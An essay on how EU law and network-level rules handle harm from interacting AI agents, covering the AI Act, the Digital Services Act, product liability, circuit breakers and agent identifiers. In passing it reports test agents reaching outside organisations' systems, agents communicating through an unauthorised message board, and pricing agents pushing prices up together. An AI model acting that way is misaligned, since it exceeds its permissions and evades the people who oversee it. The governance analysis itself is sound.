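Nugteren suggests using competition law against collusion that resembles a cartel, a secret agreement between competitors. That is reasonable, but it leaves out cases where prices rise as they would under a cartel without any agreement. Lawmakers could ban matching high prices even without an agreement, but the ban might also catch two bakers who read each other's price lists. Lawmakers would need a way to distinguish ordinary responses to competitors' prices from software that makes competition pointless.

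Most other interactive harm, such as a blackout or a false label in a welfare system, does not restrict competition. Competition law can also make prevention harder. The four home-energy firms could avoid the blackout by telling one another when their agents will switch on, but competitors that exchange commercially sensitive plans risk breaking the law. They would have to design the exchange carefully, perhaps by sending their figures to the network operator.

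### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, uses a broader idea of systemic risk than the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues explain that its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce four groups of risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. None of these risks has to come from an advanced AI model. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act.

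Suppose sellers on an online marketplace with 60 million users run pricing programs from many companies, and the programs push one another's prices up, as the two booksellers' programs did. Each seller sees only part of the process, but the marketplace has a record of every price. The marketplace must also assess effects on fundamental rights, which under the DSA include consumer protection. The DSA might therefore require a company with the relevant data to look for the harm, which the AI Act does not do for the home-energy agents.

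Whether it would do so in practice is uncertain. Hacker and colleagues still count interactions between AI agents among the risks that both laws overlook. They also say it is unsettled whether a platform has to assess one recommendation program, the whole platform or the wider network around it. A marketplace that assessed only its own recommendation program would miss the sellers' software.

The size threshold is another problem. If the same pricing agents work across two marketplaces with 30 million users each, neither marketplace reaches the 45 million threshold, although together they may serve more people than one that does. Many systems also interact outside large online platforms. These duties do not cover petrol stations, power networks or welfare agencies, and share trading relies on separate safeguards such as automatic trading halts.

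The largest platforms may be subject to both laws at once. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, warn that these platforms may have to carry out risk assessments under both simultaneously, especially if they offer a general-purpose model through their service. They recommend joint guidance and better coordination between authorities. This could reduce duplicate work for companies subject to both laws, but it would not create a duty for the four home-energy firms.

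## The case that liability law can cover what the AI Act leaves out

Someone who loses food, health or data in a blackout can sue whether or not the AI Act placed any duties on the companies involved. Supporters of liability law therefore expect it to reach interactive harm that the Act leaves out. Their argument has four steps:

1. Liability starts from harm that has already happened, so lawmakers do not have to predict which systems will be dangerous.
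2. It needs no list of risky uses. A claimant can sue over a home-energy agent as well as over a high-risk system.
3. A claimant can sue several companies at once, and the court can examine what their systems did together.
4. A company that may have to pay damages has a reason to study which other systems its product will meet, even if no rule requires it to.

Even if that reason turns out to be weak, victims who win their cases still receive compensation.

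The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, applies the point about incentives to AI in general. It offers liability as a complement to regulation, because it also considers safety requirements before sale crucial for avoiding catastrophe. CEPA argues that technology companies should bear the cost of the risks they create, because small businesses and citizens who adopt AI now absorb most of it. Both arguments apply equally to a single faulty system. In 2019, a group of experts convened by the European Commission came closer to the problem of interacting systems by proposing a rule for products that several companies supply together. Otherwise, the case for using liability against interactive harm rests mainly on the general wording of the EU's new product liability law.

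### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its no-fault liability. Article 4 now expressly counts software as a product, and according to the preamble this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A provider of an AI system under the AI Act is a manufacturer under the directive.

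Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product, but a digital service can count as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. If a home-energy firm sends its agents price forecasts that the agents need to set their schedules, a flaw in the forecasting service can make the product defective.

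The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules. A single blackout could involve both regimes if three home-energy firms sold their agents before that date and the fourth sold its agents later. The older rules left it unclear whether software was a product, and they contain a €500 threshold for property damage that the new directive drops. An update can bring an old agent under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification. A routine bug fix would not qualify, but an update that lets a water-heater program take control of car charging might.

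The directive does not bind companies until their country writes it into national law. About two months before the deadline, two countries, Hungary and Croatia, had finished, another 12 had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress (Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill either, according to Januschewsky's post on an Austrian business blog (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

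If a country misses the deadline, a household there normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. A court can interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows.

### When a program that works can be defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An unsafe design can be a defect even if nothing breaks.

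Courts must consider all the circumstances, and those the article lists include the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through a connection between them. The European Parliament and Council give the smart home as an example. Suppose a heating controller turns the heating off whenever another company's sensor reports an open window. If the window is left open on a frosty night, the heating stays off and the pipes burst. Each device has worked as designed, but a court could find that the controller's maker should have allowed for this. The AI Act would probably not require either company to test the combination, because these devices are unlikely to be high-risk.

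This provision fits agents in different households less well. The home-energy agents affect the network but not one another's behaviour, so they have no effect "on the product". It is also a stretch to say that a family uses its agent together with the one in a stranger's house. The balancing agents fit better, because each reacts to a load the others have just changed, and a single network connects them.

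The list in Article 7 is not exhaustive, so a court could still ask whether the public may expect a home-energy program not to switch on 50,000 homes at the same moment. The claimant could point out that a small software change would spread the starting times and cut the peak. A competitor's product that already did this would be useful evidence, but it would not settle the case, since Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists.

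The firm could reply that its customers paid for cheap electricity, that its agents are safe inside the home and that the network can easily carry their load. This is a serious defence, because if the court judges each product by what it does alone, the directive misses the same harms as the AI Act. The directive's wording allows a court to consider the combined effect of many products but does not clearly require it.

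### Evidence, defences and joint liability

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 helps by letting courts order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.

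This could be particularly useful for interactive harm. None of the four balancing firms knows how strongly its competitors' agents correct the load, but a claimant who sues all four could obtain each firm's figure and use them together to explain the swings. The lawsuit would collect information that the AI Act leaves spread across the firms, although only after the damage has occurred.

Some of the best evidence may belong to companies that nobody is suing. A network operator's records, for example, could show how quickly demand rose before the power failed. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, and according to A&O Shearman, German courts will be able to order suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence in cases between other parties. A third party can still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal does not create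 a presumption that the defendant's product is defective.

Article 10 contains further presumptions in the claimant's favour:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Use in the home-energy case |
|---|---|---|
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Probably none, because the AI Act sets no safety requirements for these agents |
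| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect | None, because every agent worked correctly |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Possible, but only after proof of a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two the claimant could not prove | The best chance |

The first row shows that liability law depends more on the AI Act than supporters of the liability approach suggest. If the balancing agents are high-risk, the Act will require them to keep logs, and a missing logging function will count against the maker in court. The Act doesn't require the home-energy agents to keep logs, so the gap in regulation also makes the victim's case harder to prove.

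The presumption in the last row partly makes up for this. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes this presumption easier to use there. The defendant can try to rebut any of the presumptions.

One defence in Article 11 is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The first three home-energy firms might argue that their agents were safe until the fourth firm arrived. However, they lose this defence if the defect is due to software still under their control, or to the lack of an update needed for safety. Software remains under a manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Firms that can still update their agents therefore could not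 escape liability just because the danger arose after the sale.

Here the directive handles risk from interacting systems better than the AI Act, which does not require older systems to be reassessed when a competitor arrives. The directive does not oblige firms to supply updates, but a firm that notices the growing danger and does nothing may have to pay compensation.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Proving that the firm itself did not know is not enough. The defence looks weak for the home-energy agents, because engineers have long understood what happens when many appliances start at once. It would be stronger for agents that had developed a way of signalling to each other that no researcher had seen before. Member states may remove the defence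 for certain types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. If one company is bankrupt, the loss falls on the remaining companies rather than the victim. A company also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's conduct contributed to the damage.

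But Article 12 applies only to companies that are each liable in their own right. If a court finds that none of the four companies' agents is defective, there is no liability to share. The companies' common supplier might also be a defendant. If all four agents rely on a defective AI model that their makers chose to build in, the model's provider can be liable as a component manufacturer, unless the defect in the finished product comes from the design or instructions of the company that used the model.

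### A household's claim after the blackout

Suppose the four home-energy firms' agents cause a six-hour blackout. A couple in the region who have no such agent could still be entitled to compensation, because Article 5 gives that right to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product, whether or not they bought it.

One of them depends on an oxygen machine with a battery that lasts three hours, and has to spend a week in hospital. The food in the freezer spoils, and a surge destroys the freezer itself when the power returns. The other partner is a freelance translator who cannot work that day. The power cut also corrupts files on the computer. The amounts are invented, but Article 6 and the preamble determine which of them the couple can claim:

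| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital costs and lost wages of the oxygen user | €5,000 | Yes, because they result from a personal injury |
| Spoiled food | €250 | Yes, as damage to private property |
| Freezer | €600 | Yes, because it is not the defective product |
| Recovery of family photos | €150 | Yes, because nobody used the photos for work |
| Recovery of a half-finished translation | €200 | No, because it is professional data |
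| Translator's fee for the lost day | €400 | No, because it results from neither an injury nor damage to property or private data |

The couple can therefore claim €6,000 of their €6,600 loss, and they may also receive compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. If the surge had also destroyed the computer, they could claim for it even though the translator also uses it for work. The directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, but it excludes data used for any professional purpose. A café next door would get nothing for its spoiled stock. The directive compensates only natural persons, which rules out a company, and if an individual owns the café, the stock is exclusively professional property.

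The couple may find it simplest to sue the maker of the oxygen machine. According to the directive's preamble, people can expect an especially high level of safety from life-sustaining devices, so a court might find a three-hour battery inadequate. There would be one defendant, and the machine would be available for inspection. The maker could not reduce its liability by blaming the home-energy firms. Such a claim would compensate the injured partner and put pressure on the maker to fit larger batteries, but it would not change how the agents behave.

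For the food in the freezer, the couple might claim that the electricity was defective, because Article 4 counts electricity as a product. Electricity could be defective if it surges and destroys appliances. The claim is harder to make here, because the food spoiled when no electricity arrived.

If the couple sue the four home-energy firms, they first need enough evidence to make their claim plausible. A public report on the blackout might show that demand jumped by 600 MW just as the price fell. The court could then order the firms to disclose their agents' rules, which would show that all the agents start immediately at the same price. The couple would argue that this design is unsafe when similar products are common, and each firm would reply that its own 150 MW was harmless. If the court sides with the couple and rejects the firms' defences, they will have proved their damage and four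 defects. They must still prove that those defects caused the blackout, which is often the hardest step in a case about interacting systems.

### The AI Liability Directive and the calls to revive it

The café owner would have to claim under national law, which usually means proving that someone was at fault. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. In a draft of the product liability law, the Council of the EU described the proposal as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI. It would not have made anyone liable without fault or added new types of recoverable damage. But unlike the product liability rules, it would have helped businesses as well as individuals.

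The proposal had two main parts. The first would have allowed a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, and to presume a breach of the duty of care if the defendant refused. The second would have required the court to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

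The proposal would have done little for the café owner. The home-energy agents are probably not high-risk, so the rule on disclosure would not have applied. The owner would also have had to prove that a firm was careless. The presumption could then have linked the firm's carelessness to its agents' decision to switch on, but that link would hardly be in doubt. It would be harder to link one firm's agents to a blackout that took four firms' agents to cause, and the proposal left the claimant to prove that link. It was designed for cases in which nobody can see why a single AI system did something.

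The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. CEPA considers this a mistake, arguing that national tort law and the revised product liability rules are insufficient and that the EU needs a single set of liability rules to end the fragmentation.

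The debate returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. He said they had warned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintained at a summit in Dublin that autumn that the AI Act was enough to handle autonomous agents.

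Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported on 26 October that the Parliament was divided over bringing the rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison supports holding AI companies liable in general, but an exploding charger is a single defective product, which the revised product liability rules already cover.

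The attack on Hugging Face is a better argument for new rules. The victim was a company, so it could not claim under the Product Liability Directive. The agents were also still in testing, and a manufacturer is not liable under the directive for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. New rules on fault could cover such cases, though not necessarily harm that involves several unconnected companies.

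### A rule for products that belong together

The expert group's 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, addresses damage caused by products to which several companies contribute. The victim may be able to show that the product caused the damage but not which company's part was responsible. Under an ordinary burden of proof, each company could blame the others and the victim might get nothing.

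The group proposed a special rule for a "commercial and technological unit", in which two or more companies cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide different parts. If the victim proves that at least one part caused the damage in a way that leads to liability, but cannot prove which, all the companies that might be responsible would be jointly and severally liable. To decide whether the parts form a unit, a court would consider whether the companies market them together, how much the parts depend on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

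For example, a smoke detector from one company might send its signal through a second company's hub to an alarm service run by a third. The companies advertise the three parts as a package. A fire breaks out, no alarm reaches the owner, and the records show only that the signal was lost because of a defect somewhere along the way. The owner could claim full damages from any of the companies, and they could use their contracts and technical records to settle the matter among themselves. This seems fair, because they chose to work together and are much better placed than the owner to find the fault.

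The four home-energy firms would not form such a unit, because they compete for customers, have no agreement with one another and sell products that work independently. Two agents from unconnected companies that interact through a common protocol are a harder case. The agents may depend on each other technically during an exchange, but each can also work with thousands of others. The companies do not market them together, and they cooperate only weakly, by following the same technical standard.

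The rule also solves a different problem, where at least one part caused the damage in a way that makes someone liable but the victim cannot tell which part it was. In the home-energy case, everyone may know what each agent did, and the dispute is over whether any of the firms did something wrong. A court that applied the rule to competitors would make them responsible for one another's products, even though they cannot inspect those products or choose who else is in the market. The revised directive did not adopt the rule and provides for joint liability only when each company is already liable.

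### Losses that remain uncompensated

The main objection to relying on liability is that it does not cover many of the likely losses. Wachter's examples include bias and financial losses from faulty AI. The directive's preamble confirms much of this, stating that pure economic loss (financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to property), discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves lead to liability.

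This distinction mattered a great deal in the English case *Spartan Steel* (1973), in which a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. Its largest loss was the £1,767 profit on four more batches that it could not produce during the power cut. It recovered none of that, even though one company was clearly at fault and nobody doubted what had caused the cut.

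The directive does not cover the best-documented cases of interactive harm, because the losses were purely financial. German drivers paid more for petrol, and investors sold shares at the bottom of the Flash Crash. A welfare applicant whom several agencies' agents wrongly label as high-risk may lose benefits and suffer discrimination, but the directive compensates neither unless it leads to a recognised injury or another covered type of damage. Among the examples in which nobody intends damage, the directive mainly helps with those that end in physical harm, such as the blackout.

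Supporters can reply that victims can also bring claims outside the Product Liability Directive, which leaves contract law, national fault liability and other compensation rules intact. French law has no blanket exclusion for pure economic loss, while German law generally does not compensate it in negligence claims. Data-protection law allows compensation for non-material harm, which could help the welfare applicant, and victims of a cartel can recover the excess price they paid. But the applicant would first need to prove a breach of data-protection law, and the drivers would need to prove a breach of competition law.

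Another reply is that liability can make a company more careful even if the company pays for only some of the losses. If home-energy firms have to compensate households for spoiled food, they may stagger their agents' starting times, which would also protect the café and the translator. How well this works depends on the likely size of the damages compared with the cost of prevention.

Collective actions deal with valid claims that are too small for individuals to pursue. Under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, approved bodies such as consumer organisations can sue for compensation on behalf of many consumers, and the Product Liability Directive leaves this option open. If 10,000 households each lost €250 of food, their combined claim would be €2.5 million. A €100,000 expert analysis, which no single household could justify, would cost each of them €10 if they shared it.

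Insurers can also combine claims. If a health insurer has paid the hospital costs of 300 people injured in the blackout, Article 5 allows it to take over their claims to the extent that national law or a contract transfers them. An insurer has lawyers and statisticians, and it may spot a pattern in its records that no patient could see.

Neither a consumer organisation nor an insurer can recover a loss for which the law provides no compensation. A million drivers who each paid €1.40 too much have lost €1.4 million together, but a consumer organisation can recover it only if the law gives the drivers a claim. Compensation for damage to institutions is even harder to get. If a chain of errors leads people to stop trusting the welfare system, the agencies may be able to calculate what it costs to correct the records and reopen cases, and national law might let them recover some of this from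 a supplier. But a consumer organisation or an insurer cannot claim for the loss of trust itself.

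## The case for rules on the network itself

If the home-energy agents had to take turns, the region would keep its power and no court would have to decide whose agent was defective. Supporters of network rules therefore want to regulate the places where systems interact, such as a marketplace, a power grid or a communication protocol. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this with road safety. Driving lessons improve individual drivers, but a town also needs traffic lights and roundabouts to prevent collisions between them.

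### The model from financial markets

Stock exchanges have had such rules for decades. Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, places duties on exchanges as well as on the companies that trade there. Its rules on *Regulated Markets* require an exchange to have enough capacity for peak volumes of orders and messages, keep trading orderly under severe stress and test its systems fully. An exchange must also limit how many orders a trader places for each completed trade, offer traders a place to test their algorithms, and be able to pause trading when a price moves sharply. Traders must label orders that come from an algorithm and identify the algorithm.

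EU exchanges set their own thresholds for pausing trading and report them to the national authority, which passes them on to ESMA, the EU's financial-markets authority. ESMA revised the technical standards in April 2025. According to PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers*, the new text gives exchanges more guidance on how to account for volatility and the number of waiting orders, and it requires clearer disclosure of the thresholds to regulators and the public.

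US rules set common thresholds. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, share trading across the country generally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. Each share also has a price band, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes.

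A kill switch is narrower than a halt. *RTS 7* (2015), a draft of the detailed EU rules, describes it as an emergency way to cancel unexecuted orders. It works best when one company is at fault. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Cancelling Knight's orders would have removed the problem. When many properly working programs cause a crash together, an exchange does not know whose orders to cancel, so it has to halt trading for everyone.

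Stopping every participant gives people time but does not by itself end a feedback loop. Suppose trading programs sell after every fall, and buyers are so scarce that each round of selling pushes the price down 1.2 times as far as the last. A first fall of 1% leads to falls of 1.2% and 1.44%, and the tenth further fall is about 6%. If trading stops for five minutes and resumes with the same few buyers, the falls start growing again. But if the pause attracts enough buyers to halve the effect of each sale, each fall is 0.6 times the last. After another fall of 1%, the price then loses at most about 1.5% more before it settles.

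The five-second stop during the Flash Crash may have worked this way, since the price steadied when trading resumed. China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new rules stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On two days in one week, the market fell 5%, reopened, and was down 7% within minutes. The regulator suspended the rules after the second closure.

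One explanation is that traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being locked in, which pushes the price towards the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing find this "magnet effect" in a mathematical model of a market-wide halt, where the halt narrows the day's price range but makes prices more volatile. China's two thresholds were close together, which probably strengthened the effect. Halts can also cut the links between markets. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds while some of the shares in them were not trading.

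The evidence therefore supports trading halts as a way to interrupt a fall that has little to do with news, but not as a general cure. Even this limited success depends on conditions that exchanges can meet more easily than most networks. An exchange sees every order, has a contract with every member and can stop all trading on its own systems with one command. The open internet has no membership list and no central way to stop activity, so an agent that one website turns away can go to another.

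### Two rules for the home-energy agents

A power grid is more like an exchange than like the open internet, because its operator can measure the total load and every water heater and car charger has to connect to the grid. Regulators could therefore adapt two of the market safeguards to the home-energy agents. Together, the four firms' agents add 600 MW of load to a network with 500 MW to spare.

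The simpler rule requires each agent to pick a random delay when the price drops and wait that long before starting. The agents do not have to communicate, and no firm has to know how many competitors it has. Because the rule applies to every firm, none loses customers by being the only one to wait.

Great Britain already has a rule like this. Since 2022, new home car chargers have had to come with a default random delay of up to ten minutes, which the user can override. In the home-energy example, a ten-minute delay would turn a sudden jump into a rise of 1 MW per second. The load would pass 500 MW after just over eight minutes, which might give the operator time to react. But the delay has to be long compared with the task to lower the peak, and each home draws power for two hours, so all of them would still be running at once after ten minutes.

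Alternatively, the operator could limit the agents to 500 MW in total, or an average of 2.5 kW for each of the 200,000 homes. The firms would then have their customers' 3 kW appliances take turns running. The table compares the two rules and adds a fifth firm with another 50,000 homes.

| Rule | Peak with four firms | Time until every home is finished | Peak with five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 MW | 2 hours, if the power stayed on | 750 MW |
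| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 600 MW | 2 hours 10 minutes, if the power stayed on | 750 MW |
| Random delay of up to 4 hours | About 300 MW | 6 hours | About 375 MW |
| Limit of 500 MW | 500 MW | 2 hours 24 minutes | 500 MW |

The limit uses the network better and adjusts to a new competitor, unlike the AI Act's assessments of single systems. In practice the operator would set it somewhat below 500 MW to keep a reserve. Germany has a related rule. Since January 2024, local network operators have been able to temporarily reduce the power of newly installed car chargers and heat pumps to prevent an overload, and the households pay lower network charges in return. But each device keeps at least 4.2 kW, so the rule would not affect the 3 kW appliances in the example.

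A limit also creates new dangers. If the operator lifts it at midnight, all the waiting appliances may start at once. An attacker who can imitate the operator's signal could control 200,000 homes. A random delay avoids both dangers because it needs no central signal.

Agents that balance the network need a different rule. The four balancing firms overshot because they all corrected the same deviation at once. If they took turns, and each measured the load again before acting, the deviation would shrink as steadily as it does with one firm. They would still overshoot if the rule only delayed corrections they had already calculated, so it would have to specify when each agent measures as well as when it acts.

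### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

When agents meet online, nobody may know how many there are or whom they work for. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) point to shipping, where vessels broadcast their position, speed and identity. They want registries, unique identifiers and central incident reporting for AI systems.

In the design that Chan and colleagues describe, an agent identifier belongs to one running copy of an agent. Suppose a travel agent creates three helpers that book a flight, a hotel and a car. The identifier would let the hotel see that the helper booking the room belongs to the same group as the one booking the flight. Today's login tokens cannot do this, because each works with only one service. The identifier needs a cryptographic signature so that other agents cannot copy it. It can also carry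 certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use. A separate step, identity binding, links the agent to a person or company.

Companies have begun to adopt identifiers for their own agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends that each agent have a unique, verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It also recommends that the organisation issue all identities from one central system and record whether an agent is acting independently or for somebody else. Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud already sell such systems. IMDA acknowledges that existing technology does not work well when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents.

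Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, and the May version added risks from interacting agents, including pricing agents that settle on higher prices. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary. The framework's advice is also meant for individual organisations. A company that follows it will know which agents it runs, but its central register does not cover competitors' agents, so two charging companies could both comply and their agents could still together black out a town.

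Identifiers are more useful with a record of what the agents did. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, wants the law to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, which company built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Nugteren makes a similar proposal but would vary the level of detail and the storage period with the risk.

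Parts of this already exist. The OpenTelemetry project has published a common format for recording agents' actions, and NIST, the US standards institute, began work on agent standards in February 2026. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 that writes every step, including blocked ones, to a tamper-proof log. According to Srinivasan, the missing part is a legal duty to use such tools across companies.

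A log of hand-offs would cover only direct interaction. The home-energy agents never hand anything to one another, so their logs would contain no entry about the other firms. To detect their combined effect, somebody has to record the thing they share, which is the load on the network. Exchanges do this as a matter of course, because every order passes through their systems. (Whether a log can identify the agent at fault is a separate question.)

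Chan and colleagues also propose a measure similar to a trading halt. A website could give agents a separate entrance, which they call an agent channel, and close it in an emergency while people continue to use the site. If a harmful instruction doubles its reach every round and the website is its only route, closing the channel after ten rounds would limit it to about 1,000 agents.

The channel would have to be faster or simpler than the ordinary website to attract agents. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that this incentive might not last, because agents were likely to get better at using websites made for people. IMDA now describes agents that can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser. Websites may therefore have to require agents to use the channel, and to do that they must be able to recognise agents.

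### Shared tests, joint reports and someone to watch the whole

Identifiers and logs help mainly once agents are in use. Nugteren also wants test environments where several providers can try out their agents together. The four balancing firms could connect their agents to a simulated network, and the growing swings would appear within minutes. The firms would not have to share their code or settings, because the simulation would need only the agents' actions. It could also add copies of each agent to test what happens as the market grows.

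IMDA recommends testing agents individually and together, but notes that outcomes are harder to anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries. Computer Weekly reports that IMDA is preparing separate guidelines on testing. Nugteren wants technical standards to include shared tests, but only after practical pilots. Financial regulation suggests that a duty to test may have limited effect. Under *RTS 7*, an exchange could accept a trader's declaration that it had tested its algorithm and did not have to check whether the test was adequate.

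After an incident, companies would need to combine what they know. Nugteren asks the Commission and the AI Office to define when providers must investigate together, the minimum they must share, and who leads when several countries are involved. Users and researchers could report suspected cases too. Chan and colleagues would let agents file reports, since a company cannot see what its agent's messages did to another company's agent. But agents could flood the system with false reports, so it would need a filter. Companies may hesitate to report incidents that damage their reputation, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, which aviation already uses.

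The main argument for a body that watches the whole network is that reports come after the event, and a slow rise in petrol prices may never look like an incident. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) add in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* that when harm spreads from system to system, early action may prevent it even if the information is poor, and waiting for better information may take too long. They want risk thresholds that trigger a response in time, and expect that automated oversight may be necessary because people cannot check so many interactions by hand.

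Some sectors have such bodies. Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report price changes to a unit of the federal competition authority, which creates the kind of record researchers need to detect a joint price rise. But the unit also makes the prices public almost immediately, so pricing programs can react to them. In finance, the European Systemic Risk Board looks for dangers across the whole system, but it can only issue warnings and recommendations. For AI agents, Nugteren proposes a team of specialists in the AI Office that would work with energy, finance and competition regulators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the tools for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature than other agent infrastructure.

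### Objections and replies

Privacy is a serious objection to identifiers and logs. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could expose people to threats and discourage whistleblowers, and that a leaked log could help attackers choose targets. They suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the identities and disclose them only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An identifier could also confirm that a real person is responsible without naming them.

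These measures protect names better than they protect content. If a clinic's agent consults another agent about a patient, a log of the instructions may contain the diagnosis. Network operators need less detailed information. To enforce a limit on the home-energy agents, an operator needs each firm's total load, not the hour at which a particular family charges its car. Surveillance is therefore a stronger objection to recording every conversation between agents than to measuring their effect on a shared resource.

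Logging every hand-off also costs more than adding a random delay, because it requires storage, security and staff rather than a few lines of code. Nugteren's proposal to match the records to the risk would spare small companies some of this expense, but someone would have to judge the risk of an interaction before knowing who or what the agent will interact with.

Control of the network also brings power over competitors. A large company could run an identifier system that does not recognise other companies' agents. Even without abuse, a protocol can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which lets any network claim to know a route. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that wanted to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, a more secure version of the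 protocol has been slow to spread. Chan and colleagues recommend standards that work across companies, procedures for updating them, and a specialised body like the one that maintains internet standards. These measures would reduce the risk of private control, but many companies would need time to agree on them.

Certificates may also create false confidence. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. They would require oversight of the certifiers, which adds more cost.

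Critics can also ask who would enforce these rules where there is no operator. Chan and colleagues expect online platforms to do much of the enforcement, because a platform can refuse agents without an identifier. Other agents could avoid uncertified ones, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites. This reply is convincing when an agent needs others to cooperate, but a petrol-pricing program can read a competitor's price and match it without anyone's permission.

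Some agents will stay outside any scheme. Ships that evade sanctions switch off their tracking signals, and the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test communicated through an unauthorised message board. How much this matters depends on the harm. If half of the home-energy agents ignored a random delay of up to four hours, the load would peak at about 450 MW and the power would stay on. But if a harmful instruction copies itself, one agent outside the scheme can be enough to start it again.

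## Whether interactive harm can be foreseen and traced

A random delay on water heaters can keep the power on even if no firm could have predicted a blackout and no court could say who caused it. But people who think the AI Act already covers interactive risk rely on duties to assess "reasonably foreseeable" dangers, so providers must be able to foresee the danger. People who rely on liability need a cause that a claimant can prove. Critics doubt that providers can foresee the harm, or that claimants can prove its cause, when agents from unconnected companies interact. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on how the harm arises, because a harm can be easy to predict and still hard to attribute to anyone.

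### Too many combinations to test

A hundred AI systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If each test takes an hour, a laboratory running day and night would need almost seven months to test the pairs and more than 18 years to test the groups of three. It would still miss the home-energy blackout, which requires four firms. Testing all 3,921,225 groups of four would take nearly 450 years, and every update to a system would make its earlier tests out of date.

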